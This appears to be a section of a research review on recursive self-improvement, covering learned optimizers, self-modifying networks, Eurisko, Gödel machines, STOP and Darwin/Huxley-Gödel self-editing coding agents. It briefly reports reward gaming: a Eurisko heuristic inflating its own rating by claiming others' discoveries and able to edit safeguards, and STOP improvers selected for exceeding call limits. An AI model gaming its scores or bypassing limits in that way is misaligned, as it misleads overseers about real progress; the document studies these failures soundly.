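In an October 2026 comparison without this help, *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* tests several optimizers on 12 tasks and measures their average improvement over Adam with its standard settings.

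| Optimizer | Tuned for each task? | Improvement over standard Adam |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own optimizer, with Adam for some language-model parameters | No | +5.3% |
| VeLO | No | +4.5% |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Yes | +3.7% |
| Adam | Yes | +2.9% |
| μLO | No | +0.4% |
| Celo2 | No | −6.0% |

Celo2 scored low partly because the test used a poor learning rate. On the image model, the rate was 0.001, about 20 times the best value Celo2's developers had found for a larger model of the same type. On graph networks, which made up nine of the 12 tasks, Celo2 did slightly better than standard Adam. VeLO, by contrast, was still strong on small models four years after its release.

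The paper's own optimizer also has not yet shown an advantage on larger models. It tied with Adam at a loss of 7.41 on a language model with 110 million parameters. Both had reached losses below 4 on a much smaller model of the same family, so the tie may only mean that neither trained the larger model well.

"Learning less" therefore explains much of Celo2's stability, but not all of it. Task augmentation produced the largest gain in Celo2's tests, and it works by making meta-training more demanding. The simpler version, which applies its learned rule to every parameter and does not orthogonalize, also remained stable on the 124-million-parameter model. Celo's learned schedule worked on large models even though its update rule did not, so learning the step size may still work.

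Changing the optimizer can also change the best settings for the rest of the training recipe. When Huang and colleagues trained image networks with learned optimizers, the networks overfitted under the data augmentation that suited AdamW and needed stronger random changes to the images. AdamW did worse with those stronger changes. Someone who swaps in a learned optimizer without retuning the rest of the recipe may therefore underestimate the optimizer's performance.

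### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

Results from reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, are more encouraging about what meta-training can discover. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a method in which a meta-learned network takes in an agent's recent predictions, actions and rewards and produces targets for its behaviour and predictions. An ordinary optimizer then adjusts the agent's parameters to bring it closer to those targets. DiscoRL therefore learns which targets to set, unlike Celo2, which learns how to update parameters for a given objective.

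The team meta-trained the rule on 57 Atari games, where it outperformed all existing hand-designed rules. It also beat strong hand-designed methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in meta-training. A version meta-trained on 103 environments did even better on other unfamiliar tasks, while a rule meta-trained on simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari. The variety and difficulty of the meta-training tasks mattered, as they had for learned optimizers in 2020.

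DiscoRL kept an advantage over hand-designed rules on unfamiliar environments, whereas Celo2 has not clearly done the same against Muon. One possible reason is that hand-designed reinforcement learning rules leave more room for improvement than hand-designed optimizers do. But DiscoRL's results do not extend directly to the level above, where the rule would improve its own discovery process. The rule trains agents that act in an environment, while the discovery process uses meta-gradients to improve the rule. Applying DiscoRL to its own discovery would first require turning that process into a reinforcement learning problem.

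### From new tasks to the level above

Better meta-generalization should make self-application less likely to fail outright. VeLO's developers attributed its failure to train an optimizer with the same design partly to the unfamiliarity of the task, and newer optimizers cope better with unfamiliar tasks. They may also cope better with noise. VeLO did badly on reinforcement learning, where gradients are noisy. When it received gradient estimates from random perturbations, as it would in an outer loop, a simulated four-legged robot it was training learned only to stand still. Celo2 matched tuned AdamW on three Atari games where VeLO had stalled, although these tests used ordinary gradients.

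Celo's evaluation also includes a small test of upward transfer, so the Google group's experiments are not the only ones. One of its 17 tasks was to train a learned optimizer, with a basic design like that of Celo's own update rule, on runs of at most 50 steps. Moudgil and colleagues report that Celo fell short of tuned Adam by an average of only 0.01 across all 17 tasks. Even if the entire shortfall came from this task, Celo would have scored at least 0.75 on it after allowing for rounding, so it cannot have failed badly at training a small optimizer. But the summary scores do not show whether Celo beat Adam on this task, and nobody used the new optimizer to train another.

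Stability also falls far short of recursive self-improvement, which requires an optimizer to keep its advantage when it trains other optimizers. Normalization and orthogonalization make Celo2 behave more like good hand-written rules, so a reasonable first guess is that it would train optimizers about as well as those rules do. If the learned part improves the final loss by only 0.01% on an ordinary task, there is little advantage to keep. A user would also have to choose a learning rate for the outer loop. Trying seven values would take about 32 hours on one graphics processor at Celo2's scale, but 28,000 TPU-months at VeLO's.

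An optimizer also does not need broad meta-generalization to be good at improving optimizers. Researchers could in principle meta-train one solely on optimizer-training tasks, and it would not matter if it failed on language models. But each training example would then contain an entire meta-training run.

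## What does each added level of optimization cost, and what does it return?

Suppose that one training run takes 1,000 steps, and that finding a good optimizer takes 1,000 such runs, or a million steps. If finding a good trainer of optimizers takes 1,000 such searches, the total is a billion steps. In general, when every level needs n evaluations of the level below, L levels need nᴸ steps. At a millisecond per step, the three levels take one second, 17 minutes and almost 12 days. A fourth level would take 32 years.

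Trying 1,000 ways to meta-train Celo2, at four and a half hours each, would take 4,500 hours on one graphics processor, or about a day on 190 of them. Large laboratories can easily do that. Another factor of 1,000 brings the total to about 500 years on one processor. For VeLO, even the first 1,000 trials would take 4 million TPU-months.

### Fewer and noisier comparisons

A budget that is ample at one level can be far too small two levels up. Suppose a team has 10 billion steps to find out which of two methods is better, and results from repeated tests of the same method have a standard deviation of s. With n tests of each method, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). The last column of the table shows twice this error, a common threshold for a clear difference.

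| Comparison | Steps per test | Tests of each method | Smallest clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimizers | 10³ | 5 million | 0.0013s |
| Two trainers of optimizers | 10⁶ | 5,000 | 0.04s |
| Two ways to produce such trainers | 10⁹ | 5 | 1.3s |

Each added level makes the smallest detectable difference about 32 times larger, if results vary equally at all levels. AIDE² had three runs on each side, which is even fewer tests than in the bottom row.

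Noise also causes errors when an outer loop keeps the best of many candidates. If the loop tests 100 equally good candidates once each, the winner typically scores 2.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Retesting the winner would expose this, but at the third level each retest takes another billion steps.

Cutting each factor from 1,000 to 100 reduces the three-level search from a billion steps to a million, but it also makes the results less reliable. Judging models after 100 steps favours optimizers that make quick early gains at the expense of later progress. Training an optimizer on small proxy tasks doesn't prepare it for large models, and averaging over fewer runs makes unstable meta-gradients even noisier. These shortcuts become harder to avoid at higher levels.

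### Fewer uses for the result

Higher levels also have fewer chances to save as many steps as they use. If an optimizer halves the length of training runs, saving 500 steps per run, and the search for it took a million steps, it must be used in 2,000 runs to save that many. A trainer that halves the length of that search saves 500,000 steps per search. If producing the trainer took a billion steps, it must also be used 2,000 times. But people train far more models than optimizers, so the trainer is less likely to reach 2,000 uses.

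Self-application could improve these returns, because an improver that works at several levels saves steps at all of them. A better trainer might also be worth the extra computation if it found optimizers that ordinary searches never find. But both benefits depend on the improvement transferring to the higher level.

### Stacked hyperparameter optimizers

The nᴸ estimate assumes that each level waits for the one below to finish. Chandra, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Descent*, avoid this by adjusting every level at every training step. Their method tunes hyperparameters, the settings that people normally choose before training, such as the step size α. For plain gradient descent, the rule is

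αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + κ ∇f(θₜ) · ∇f(θₜ₋₁)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − αₜ₊₁ ∇f(θₜ)

As with the one-step meta-gradient for a learned step size, α grows when the last two gradients point in roughly the same direction and shrinks when they point in opposite directions. The new setting κ controls how quickly α changes.

Earlier researchers derived this rule by hand, but Chandra and colleagues had ordinary backpropagation software compute it. The software records the calculation behind the loss, and an optimizer normally discards that record after every step to stop it from growing. Chandra and colleagues keep the part that links the current parameters to α and discard everything older. The same method works for momentum, Adam's other settings and κ. Another optimizer can therefore adjust κ, a further one can adjust that optimizer's step size, and so on. Each level adds only 1–2% to the running time.

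A simplified calculation shows why a taller stack tolerates worse starting values. Suppose every step size in the stack starts at 0.000001, which is far too small, and the gradient has length 1 and stays constant for 100 steps. Without any tuning, α stays at 0.000001. With one level above it, α grows steadily to 0.0001. With two, κ grows as well, so α grows faster and reaches 0.005. With three, α reaches 0.18. The first, second and third levels multiply the final α by 101, 51 and 34, so each helps less than the one before. Once α is large enough that successive gradients no longer point in similar directions, it stops growing, however tall the stack is.

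The experiments also show large gains when the starting step size is poor. On handwritten digits, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 had a test error of 8.99%, and one added level reduced it to 4.81%. Fine-tuning ResNet-152, a large image network, from a step size of 0.000001 gave an error of 91.5% with no added level and 11% with one. With three levels, a single design gave reasonable results on three benchmarks, with starting step sizes that spanned several orders of magnitude.

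Starting step sizes that are far too high remain a problem. Suppose the loss is x²/2, with x = 1, a step size α = 100, and a rate κ = 0.01 for adjusting α. After two steps x is about 9,700, and the next correction changes α to about −9,500, so the run diverges before the tuning can help. On larger networks, the stack also diverged if the upper levels started with large step sizes, so the team gave higher levels smaller starting values. People therefore still had to choose these values, though less precisely.

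### Robustness is not growing power

Chandra and colleagues provide good evidence that extra levels can be useful and add little computation. But tolerating bad settings is different from getting better at making improvements. Their test on a small language model, trained on Tolstoy's writing with Adam, shows the difference. The scores are perplexities, which measure how uncertain the model is about the next character, so lower is better.

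| Starting step size | Adam alone | Adam with one added level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 (too low) | 8.71 | 6.51 |
| 0.002 (chosen by an expert) | 5.27 | 5.41 |
| 0.01 (too high) | 5.77 | 5.45 |

The added level helped most where the starting value was worst, and it did not help where an expert had already chosen a good value. The digit experiments had a similar result. Plain gradient descent with a fixed step size of 0.59, which another stack had found, reached an error of 2.52%, compared with 4.81% for the run that tuned its step size from 0.01.

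The tests of taller stacks measured how wide a range of starting values worked. An earlier version of the paper, *Gradient Descent* (2019), found that each level widened this range about tenfold on the digits, until the curves converged after five or six levels. A wider range does not show that extra levels bring growing power, which would require taller stacks to reach results that shorter ones could not reach from any starting value. The upper levels only adjust numbers in rules that people wrote, so a level has little left to contribute once it has found good numbers.

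The method's low overhead also depends on considering only how each adjustment affects the very next loss, the shortest possible horizon. On a network for small photographs, it still learned a declining step size much like the expert schedule and matched that schedule's final test loss. This suggests that short-horizon bias does not ruin every online method, although the run started from the expert's own settings, which may have limited the damage.

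Such a stack could still help with self-application. The user must set Celo2's learning rate, and a few low-overhead levels might find a workable rate for the outer loop without a separate search.

### One network in place of a stack

However tall a stack is, nothing adjusts its top level. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, replace the levels with a single matrix of weights W that changes itself as it processes inputs. From each input, W produces an output, two vectors called the key k and the query q, and a learning rate β. The layer applies W again to the key and the query, which gives v̄ and v, and then updates the matrix:

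W_new = W + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

σ converts β to a number between 0 and 1, and φ rescales a vector so that its entries are positive and add up to 1. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a matrix. The update moves W's response to the key towards its response to the query. Since parts of W produce the key, the query and β, each update also affects how W will change itself next time.

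Irie and colleagues compared this self-modifying network with DeltaNet, a two-level design in which a network with fixed weights continually changes the weights of another. The two did about equally well at recognizing new kinds of images from a few examples. When the task switched from handwritten characters to photographs partway through, the self-modifying network got 53.3% of the photographs right and DeltaNet got 50.4%. On unfamiliar levels of six ProcGen games, the self-modifying network scored 20.0, DeltaNet 18.6, and a version that could not modify itself 15.3. The lead over DeltaNet is smaller than the spread between runs. Self-modification clearly helped, but collapsing two levels into one made only a modest difference.

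It was also cheap. In the game experiments, the self-modifying network processed 1,700 steps per second, about half the speed of a plain network.

However, people chose the form of the update, and gradient descent trained W's initial values. In the games, W returned to these values after every episode, so its changes never accumulated across episodes. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later used the same kind of matrix to learn a series of tasks, but again trained its initial values from outside. Irie and colleagues left tests of the ability to self-improve for future work, and warned that the changes may not preserve the objective the network was trained for.

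Kirsch and Schmidhuber removed the outside training as well. They point out that as long as gradient descent sets the starting values, self-modification adds nothing to what a network can represent, because an ordinary network with enough memory could store another network's weights and simulate every change to them. Self-modification becomes necessary only when no outside optimizer sets the weights.

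Their system starts with one random network. It runs a network for 1,000 steps while the network changes its own weights, then stores the result in one of 100 groups according to performance. It then picks the next network to run, strongly favoring the better groups. After about 40 rounds, this process found a network that always chose the better of two options. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps improvements, was just as effective. On a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing and kept the pole up for about 100 steps.

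Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that selection favoured good ways of self-modifying as well as good ways of balancing. This is plausible, but even at the start, the network's changes to itself may have suited the task better than random noise. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing whether later networks make better changes than earlier ones. The architecture also stayed fixed, and the paper leaves open whether the selection rule is itself a minimal meta-optimizer.

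Merging the levels doesn't remove the need for lengthy testing either. A new method of self-modification can be judged only by the changes it goes on to make, and each of those needs its own test. If judging the method takes ten rounds, that is 10,000 steps in this system, and judging a method for finding such methods takes even longer.

### Eurisko

Decades earlier, Douglas Lenat had tried to build a program that could improve its own methods of discovery. His first program, AM, explored mathematics by editing short definitions. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which edits to try and to judge which results were interesting. AM eventually stalled because it could not discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) reports that extending this kind of exploration to heuristics themselves was much harder than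 expected, and attributes the difficulty to how the programs represented their ideas.

AM's definitions were short programs in Lisp, a language with close ties to mathematics, so a small edit often produced another meaningful concept. For example, a program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then repeating this for the rest. Without the comparison, it tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number. Heuristics had no such close ties to Lisp, and Lenat (1983) writes in *EURISKO* that the same kinds of edit "almost always produced useless (often worse than useless) new rules".

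Eurisko, AM's successor, once generalized a successful heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in the condition that determined when the rule might apply. The new rule met this condition much more often but was never actually relevant. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules against repeating the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

Lenat's remedy was a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of small parts with known purposes, so that small edits usually made sense again. With it, Eurisko evaluated 1,000 new concepts in about 500 hours of work on mathematics and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory, the fields it was exploring. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) also concludes from Lenat's work that a discovery program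 needs a close match between the form of its representations and their meaning.

Eurisko was more successful at designing fleets for the war game Traveller. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that each ship involves some fifty factors. Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981, and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. One heuristic from the first year, to choose nearly but not quite extreme designs, helped produce an important ship in the second, so a method learned on one task did help on another. But Lenat reviewed the runs about every 12 hours, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and the program 40%.

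Changes to Eurisko's higher levels went worse. Eurisko could edit the code that controlled its own operation, but this always caused bugs. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating by listing itself as a discoverer of valuable conjectures that other rules had found. Since the heuristics could also edit any safeguard, Lenat finally added a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not change.

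Lenat also found that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, since it could require creating and testing a dozen concepts. The earlier calculation multiplies effort in the same way, but by 1,000 rather than 10. Eurisko's failed edits add another factor, because the average effort per useful change is the effort per test divided by the share of changes that help. If tests take ten times as much effort one level up and edits are a tenth as likely to help, each useful change takes 100 times as much effort. A better representation, or a program that proposes better edits, can increase the share of edits that help but can't reduce the effort each test takes.

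## Do the same mechanisms operate in agents that rewrite their own code?

A coding agent can improve by editing its harness while its language model stays frozen. Because the harness is ordinary code, an engineer can easily set up self-application by giving the agent its own code as its next task.

Most of the problems of learned optimizers have a counterpart here, though some are much milder.

| Problem | Learned optimizer | Agent that edits its harness |
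|---|---|---|
| Instability | Meta-gradients explode, and bad rules make training diverge | There is no meta-gradient, and the outer loop can discard a bad edit |
| Noise | The outer loop follows random errors in the meta-gradient | The outer loop keeps an edit that was only lucky |
| Short horizon | A few hundred steps decide which rule looks best | The agent's own score decides, before it has any successors |
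| Narrow experience | Meta-training covers a few small tasks | Pretraining covers a vast range of code, but perhaps little about editing agents |

The largest difference is how the outer loop finds a change. Evolution strategies change hundreds of numbers at random and need many training runs to learn which changes helped. A coding agent can read the log of a failed attempt, see that its editing tool overwrote a whole file, and fix the tool in one edit. Lenat's Eurisko had no such knowledge, and most of its early edits to its own heuristics were useless.

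### A proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described an ideal self-improver that accepts a change only after proving that it helps. This theoretical machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, whatever it knows about its environment, and the utility it should maximize, such as total future reward. It then works as follows:

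1. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code, along with attempted proofs.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone.
3. Once it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 2 rules out short-horizon bias because the option of leaving the code alone includes everything the unchanged machine might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose one rewrite would add 10 units of utility now but block a better one that the machine could soon find, which would add 30. The machine cannot prove that the first rewrite beats waiting, so it keeps searching.

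In exchange, the machine must ignore every change it cannot prove is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time also misses improvements whose proofs are too long. Agents have the more ordinary problem that nobody has axioms that predict whether a tool will help in a given set-up. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool that helps an agent in one set-up may confuse it in another.

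Replacing proofs with automatic checks does not remove the difficulty in general. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no procedure that always finishes can both reject every false improvement and find every real one. A procedure can do both if it limits the length of each evaluation and the number of proposals, but only with respect to what the limited evaluation can measure. Practical systems work within these limits by testing each change on a benchmark, which brings back the noise and short horizons that a proof would have avoided.

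### STOP: an improver that receives its own code

An early system of this kind is the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. Its improver I is a short program that receives a scoring function u, a first solution s and a language model L, and returns a better solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

The first version, I₀, asks the model for several improved solutions and returns the one with the highest score. To apply it to itself, Zelikman and colleagues defined a second score, û(I), which is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of tasks. They then passed the improver its own code as the solution:

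Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

STOP therefore selects improvers by how well they improve other programs, which is closer to upward transfer than selecting agents by how many tasks they solve. But it still does not select them by how well they improve themselves, and Zelikman and colleagues note that an improver that is better at improving ordinary programs may not be better at improving itself.

The main test was a puzzle in which a program receives strings of ten bits. Each string is labeled odd or even according to the number of ones at certain hidden positions, but some labels are wrong. The program must predict the correct labels of new strings. The average score on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 produced a gain of at least 3%.

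GPT-3.5 was worse than GPT-4 at self-improvement, even though it started with a higher score. The first improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored lower mainly because it wrote more complex programs that often ran out of time.

An edit that rarely damages a solution can often break the longer program that improves solutions. GPT-3.5, for example, mistakenly proposed improving programs by replacing random strings, with a low probability for each line. If each line has a 1% chance of damage, a 10-line solution stays intact 90% of the time, but a 100-line improver only 37%.

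GPT-4, by contrast, proposed established search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on to avoid getting stuck. It also devised ways of organizing its own calls that resembled methods published after its training data ended. An improver from the fourth round beat the original on five other tasks without further changes. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. While rewriting the improver, GPT-4 saw only the improver's code and a general description of the score, not the puzzle itself, so it had little opportunity to tailor the improver to that puzzle.

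These results show that improvements to an improver can transfer to new tasks, but they are weaker evidence that the improved improver was better at the next rewrite. Zelikman and colleagues compared later improvers' scores with the original's score, rather than with the score of what the original could have written by doing every round of rewriting itself. Some of the gain could therefore come from having more attempts.

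STOP also accepted improvements that were not real. In one case, a program returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring code calculated an accuracy of over 1,000%. When Zelikman and colleagues did not enforce the limits on calls to the language model, improvers that exceeded the limits scored higher, so STOP selected them. More tests would not have prevented either error, because the score was wrong.

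### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite can spoil the rounds that follow. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead. It starts with a simple agent that runs Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for typing commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. It then repeats these steps 80 times:

1. Pick a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
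2. Have the parent read the logs of its own benchmark attempts, propose a new feature, and write that feature into its code to create a child.
3. Test the child on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, add it to the archive and test it further, on up to 200 tasks for the most promising agents.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

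Long training runs become unstable because many factors multiply together, and the archive protects against a similar problem in self-editing agents. If each edit had a 5% chance of breaking an agent's ability to edit, and nothing checked for this, a single line of 80 edits would keep that ability only 1.7% of the time. With an archive, a broken child wastes only one attempt. The archive also keeps working agents that score below their parents. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two such drops in score, at the 4th and 56th iterations. In a control run that always continued from the latest working version, poor edits made later improvements harder, and the final agent was worse.

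A second control tests upward transfer fairly directly. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive but had the original agent do all the editing. Scores improved at first and then levelled off, whereas they kept improving when agents edited themselves. Since the two set-ups differ in who does the editing, this comparison is better evidence of upward transfer than any experiment with learned optimizers has produced.

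However, the original editor was deliberately primitive. Almost any better tool greatly helps an agent that can only replace whole files, including when it edits itself, much as the random optimizers of 2021 had a lot of room to improve as trainers. AIDE² made a similar comparison against a capable human-built agent and found no clear difference. The gain from self-editing may therefore be large when the editor is poor and shrink as the editor improves. Repeating the experiment with a stronger first agent would test this, but a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

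### Lucky edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on Polyglot show that the scores guiding an outer loop can overstate its progress. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain about a third smaller. The 50 tasks were no easier for the first agent, which scored almost the same on both sets. But a score near 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, and picking the best of many agents favours those with lucky scores.

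*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) measured how often this leads an outer loop to accept a worthless edit. Small language models answered school mathematics and science questions while another model proposed changes to their prompts. The simplest rule kept a change whenever the score rose on a reused set of 40 problems, and Shawn checked each accepted change on 120 new ones. In runs that contained one large real improvement, 30–42% of the accepted changes brought no benefit. In runs without one, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes, of which 72–100% brought no benefit. The weakest model's score fell by 4.9 percentage points.

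PACE replaces this rule with a betting game. It runs the old and new prompts on the same problems and counts only those that exactly one prompt solves. The test starts with 1 unit of wealth, multiplies it by 1.5 when the new prompt wins and by 0.5 when it loses, and accepts the change if wealth reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are ten wins and one loss. A change that brings no benefit has at most a 5% chance of ever being accepted. In the runs with a real improvement, PACE accepted that change and no others.

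However, the 5% limit applies to each change separately, so hundreds of proposals can still produce several false improvements. Reusing the same test problems creates another difficulty, because later proposals adapt to them. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, address both with a method called REUSE. The system that proposes changes learns only whether the test accepted each one, and the test demands stronger evidence as the search continues. The smallest improvement it can reliably detect is about

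√(2dL/n)

where n is the number of test cases and d is the share of cases on which the old and new versions get different results. L grows as the method divides a fixed allowance for error among more and more possible histories of the search. With 2,000 cases, eight candidates per round, a 5% allowance and d = 0.1, the threshold is 2.7 percentage points in the first round. By round 200, after three accepted changes, it is 6.3 points.

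Sun and colleagues tested several rules on a forest-type classifier that a language model edited for 200 rounds. They repeated each experiment 30 times and checked every accepted edit on 50,000 new examples.

| Rule, with 2,000 test cases | False improvements accepted | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-looking candidate | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 points |
| Modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 34 of about 192 | 3.89 points |
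| REUSE | 0 of about 96 | 7.02 points |

The first rule accepted many false improvements yet ended up as accurate as REUSE. The false improvements did little harm here because enough real ones outweighed them, whereas Shawn's weakest model got worse when no real gains were available. False improvements should therefore do more harm as real ones become harder to find. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* takes a more lenient approach than REUSE.

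The method in this 2026 paper limits the expected share of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm, rather than the chance of accepting even one false improvement.

Benchmarks for coding agents are much smaller than the test sets in these experiments. If a benchmark has 60 tasks and the edited agent's results differ from the original's on 30% of them, REUSE's formula requires even a single first-round candidate to have an advantage of about 23 percentage points, which few edits to a working agent achieve.

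### Judging an agent by its descendants

More tests make an agent's score more accurate, but the score may still be the wrong thing to measure. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding is also a better starting point for further self-editing. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption. They borrowed the term clade from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants, and defined an agent's clade-metaproductivity as

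CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ]

Here a′ ranges over agent a and all the descendants it has when the search ends, and U is the share of tasks an agent solves. CMP is therefore the expected score of the best agent in the clade. It depends on the remaining budget and the search method as well as the agent.

The closest counterpart of short-horizon bias in agents is that an agent with a high score can have disappointing descendants, just as a small step size can look best after one step and lose after 1,000. Wang and colleagues measured this problem by correlating each agent's score with the highest score among its descendants. They studied the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, a similar system that always edits the agent with the best score so far. A correlation of 1 would mean that an agent's score perfectly predicts its best descendant's score, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

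| Predictor | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade average, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The weighted figures count predictions more heavily when they are based on more tests. An agent's own score accounts for only about 8–20% (the square of the correlation) of the variation in its best descendant's score.

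Noise explains some of this weakness. If agents' true scores typically differ from the average by 5 points, and a 60-task test adds a typical error of 6.4 points, even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of about 0.6. But descendants inherit most of their ancestor's code, so good agents should have good descendants even if they are no better at editing. This makes the low correlations more striking.

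Inheritance also means that CMP doesn't isolate the ability to improve agents. In the earlier invented example, the stronger coder's clade would have the higher CMP, although both agents improved themselves by the same amount. CMP is still useful for deciding which agent to edit next.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Nobody can know an agent's true CMP before the search ends, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the results so far. It divides the total number of tests that the agent and its descendants have passed by the total number they have taken.

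Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks, and its three children solve 27, 28 and 29. Agent B solves 24, and its children solve 30, 31 and 33. A rule based on each parent's own score would select A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would select B because it compares clade averages, which include the parent and its children and are 47.5% for A and 49.2% for B.

For each agent, the machine draws a random number from a distribution centred near the average of the agent's clade, then edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide for a clade with few tests, which gives new agents a chance, and it narrows as the budget runs out. If A and B were the only agents, the machine would pick B about 64% of the time at the start of a search and about 87% with a tenth of the budget left.

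At each step, the machine also either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on one more task. It creates one when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, with an average of fewer than 15 tests each. Combining results across a clade makes so few tests per agent more useful.

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same first agent and a budget of 800 tests:

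| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Stopped by repeated errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The accuracy gains over the Darwin Gödel Machine are small. The SWE-bench scores of 56.7% and 53.3% correspond to 34 and 32 of 60 tasks, a difference that chance could easily produce. The savings in computing time are much larger, but they come partly from running edits and tests in parallel. The two systems differ in how they choose parents, choose tests and schedule work, so the comparison does not show how much the clade estimate contributed.

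A larger run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the final agent solved 40.1%, the first agent solved 34.8%, and SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent running the same model, solved 39.6%. The search therefore found a generally better coding agent, about as good as the human-designed one.

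The clade estimate reduces short-horizon bias only after an agent has descendants. A new agent has none, so its estimate is just its own score. A better estimate requires letting the agent edit itself and testing the results, just as an outer loop must train for 50,000 steps to measure how an optimizer behaves at step 50,000.

Wang and colleagues also prove that exact knowledge of CMP would be enough to make the same choices as the original Gödel machine, if only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every edit uses the same amount. However, knowing CMP exactly already means knowing which choice leads to the best final result, which the Gödel machine needs a proof to establish. The theorem shows that CMP is the right target in this setting, but it gives no guarantee for estimates of CMP from a few hundred tests.

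### How far the editing skill reaches

Improved harnesses transfer to new models more readily than early learned optimizers transferred to new networks. The Darwin Gödel Machine found its best SWE-bench agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues switched both this agent and the original to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. A better file editor is useful to many models, and each model already has broad knowledge of programming.

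Transfer between benchmarks was less even. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, achieving 89% of the gain from evolving on Polyglot directly. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, achieving only 15% of the direct gain.

Polyglot tasks mostly require writing a solution in one file, while SWE-bench tasks require finding and changing the right parts of an existing codebase. Editing a harness is more like a SWE-bench task. An outer loop that selects agents on Polyglot may therefore favor skills that help little in the next round of self-editing, even though both benchmarks measure coding.

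Some edits change the editing process itself. In the code from their runs, Wang and colleagues found an agent that had rewritten itself to make several successive modifications whenever it was told to make one. Such a change could make an agent better at improving agents, but a higher coding score would not show whether it had.

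## Do improvements to an agent's improvement procedure carry over to new domains and later rounds?

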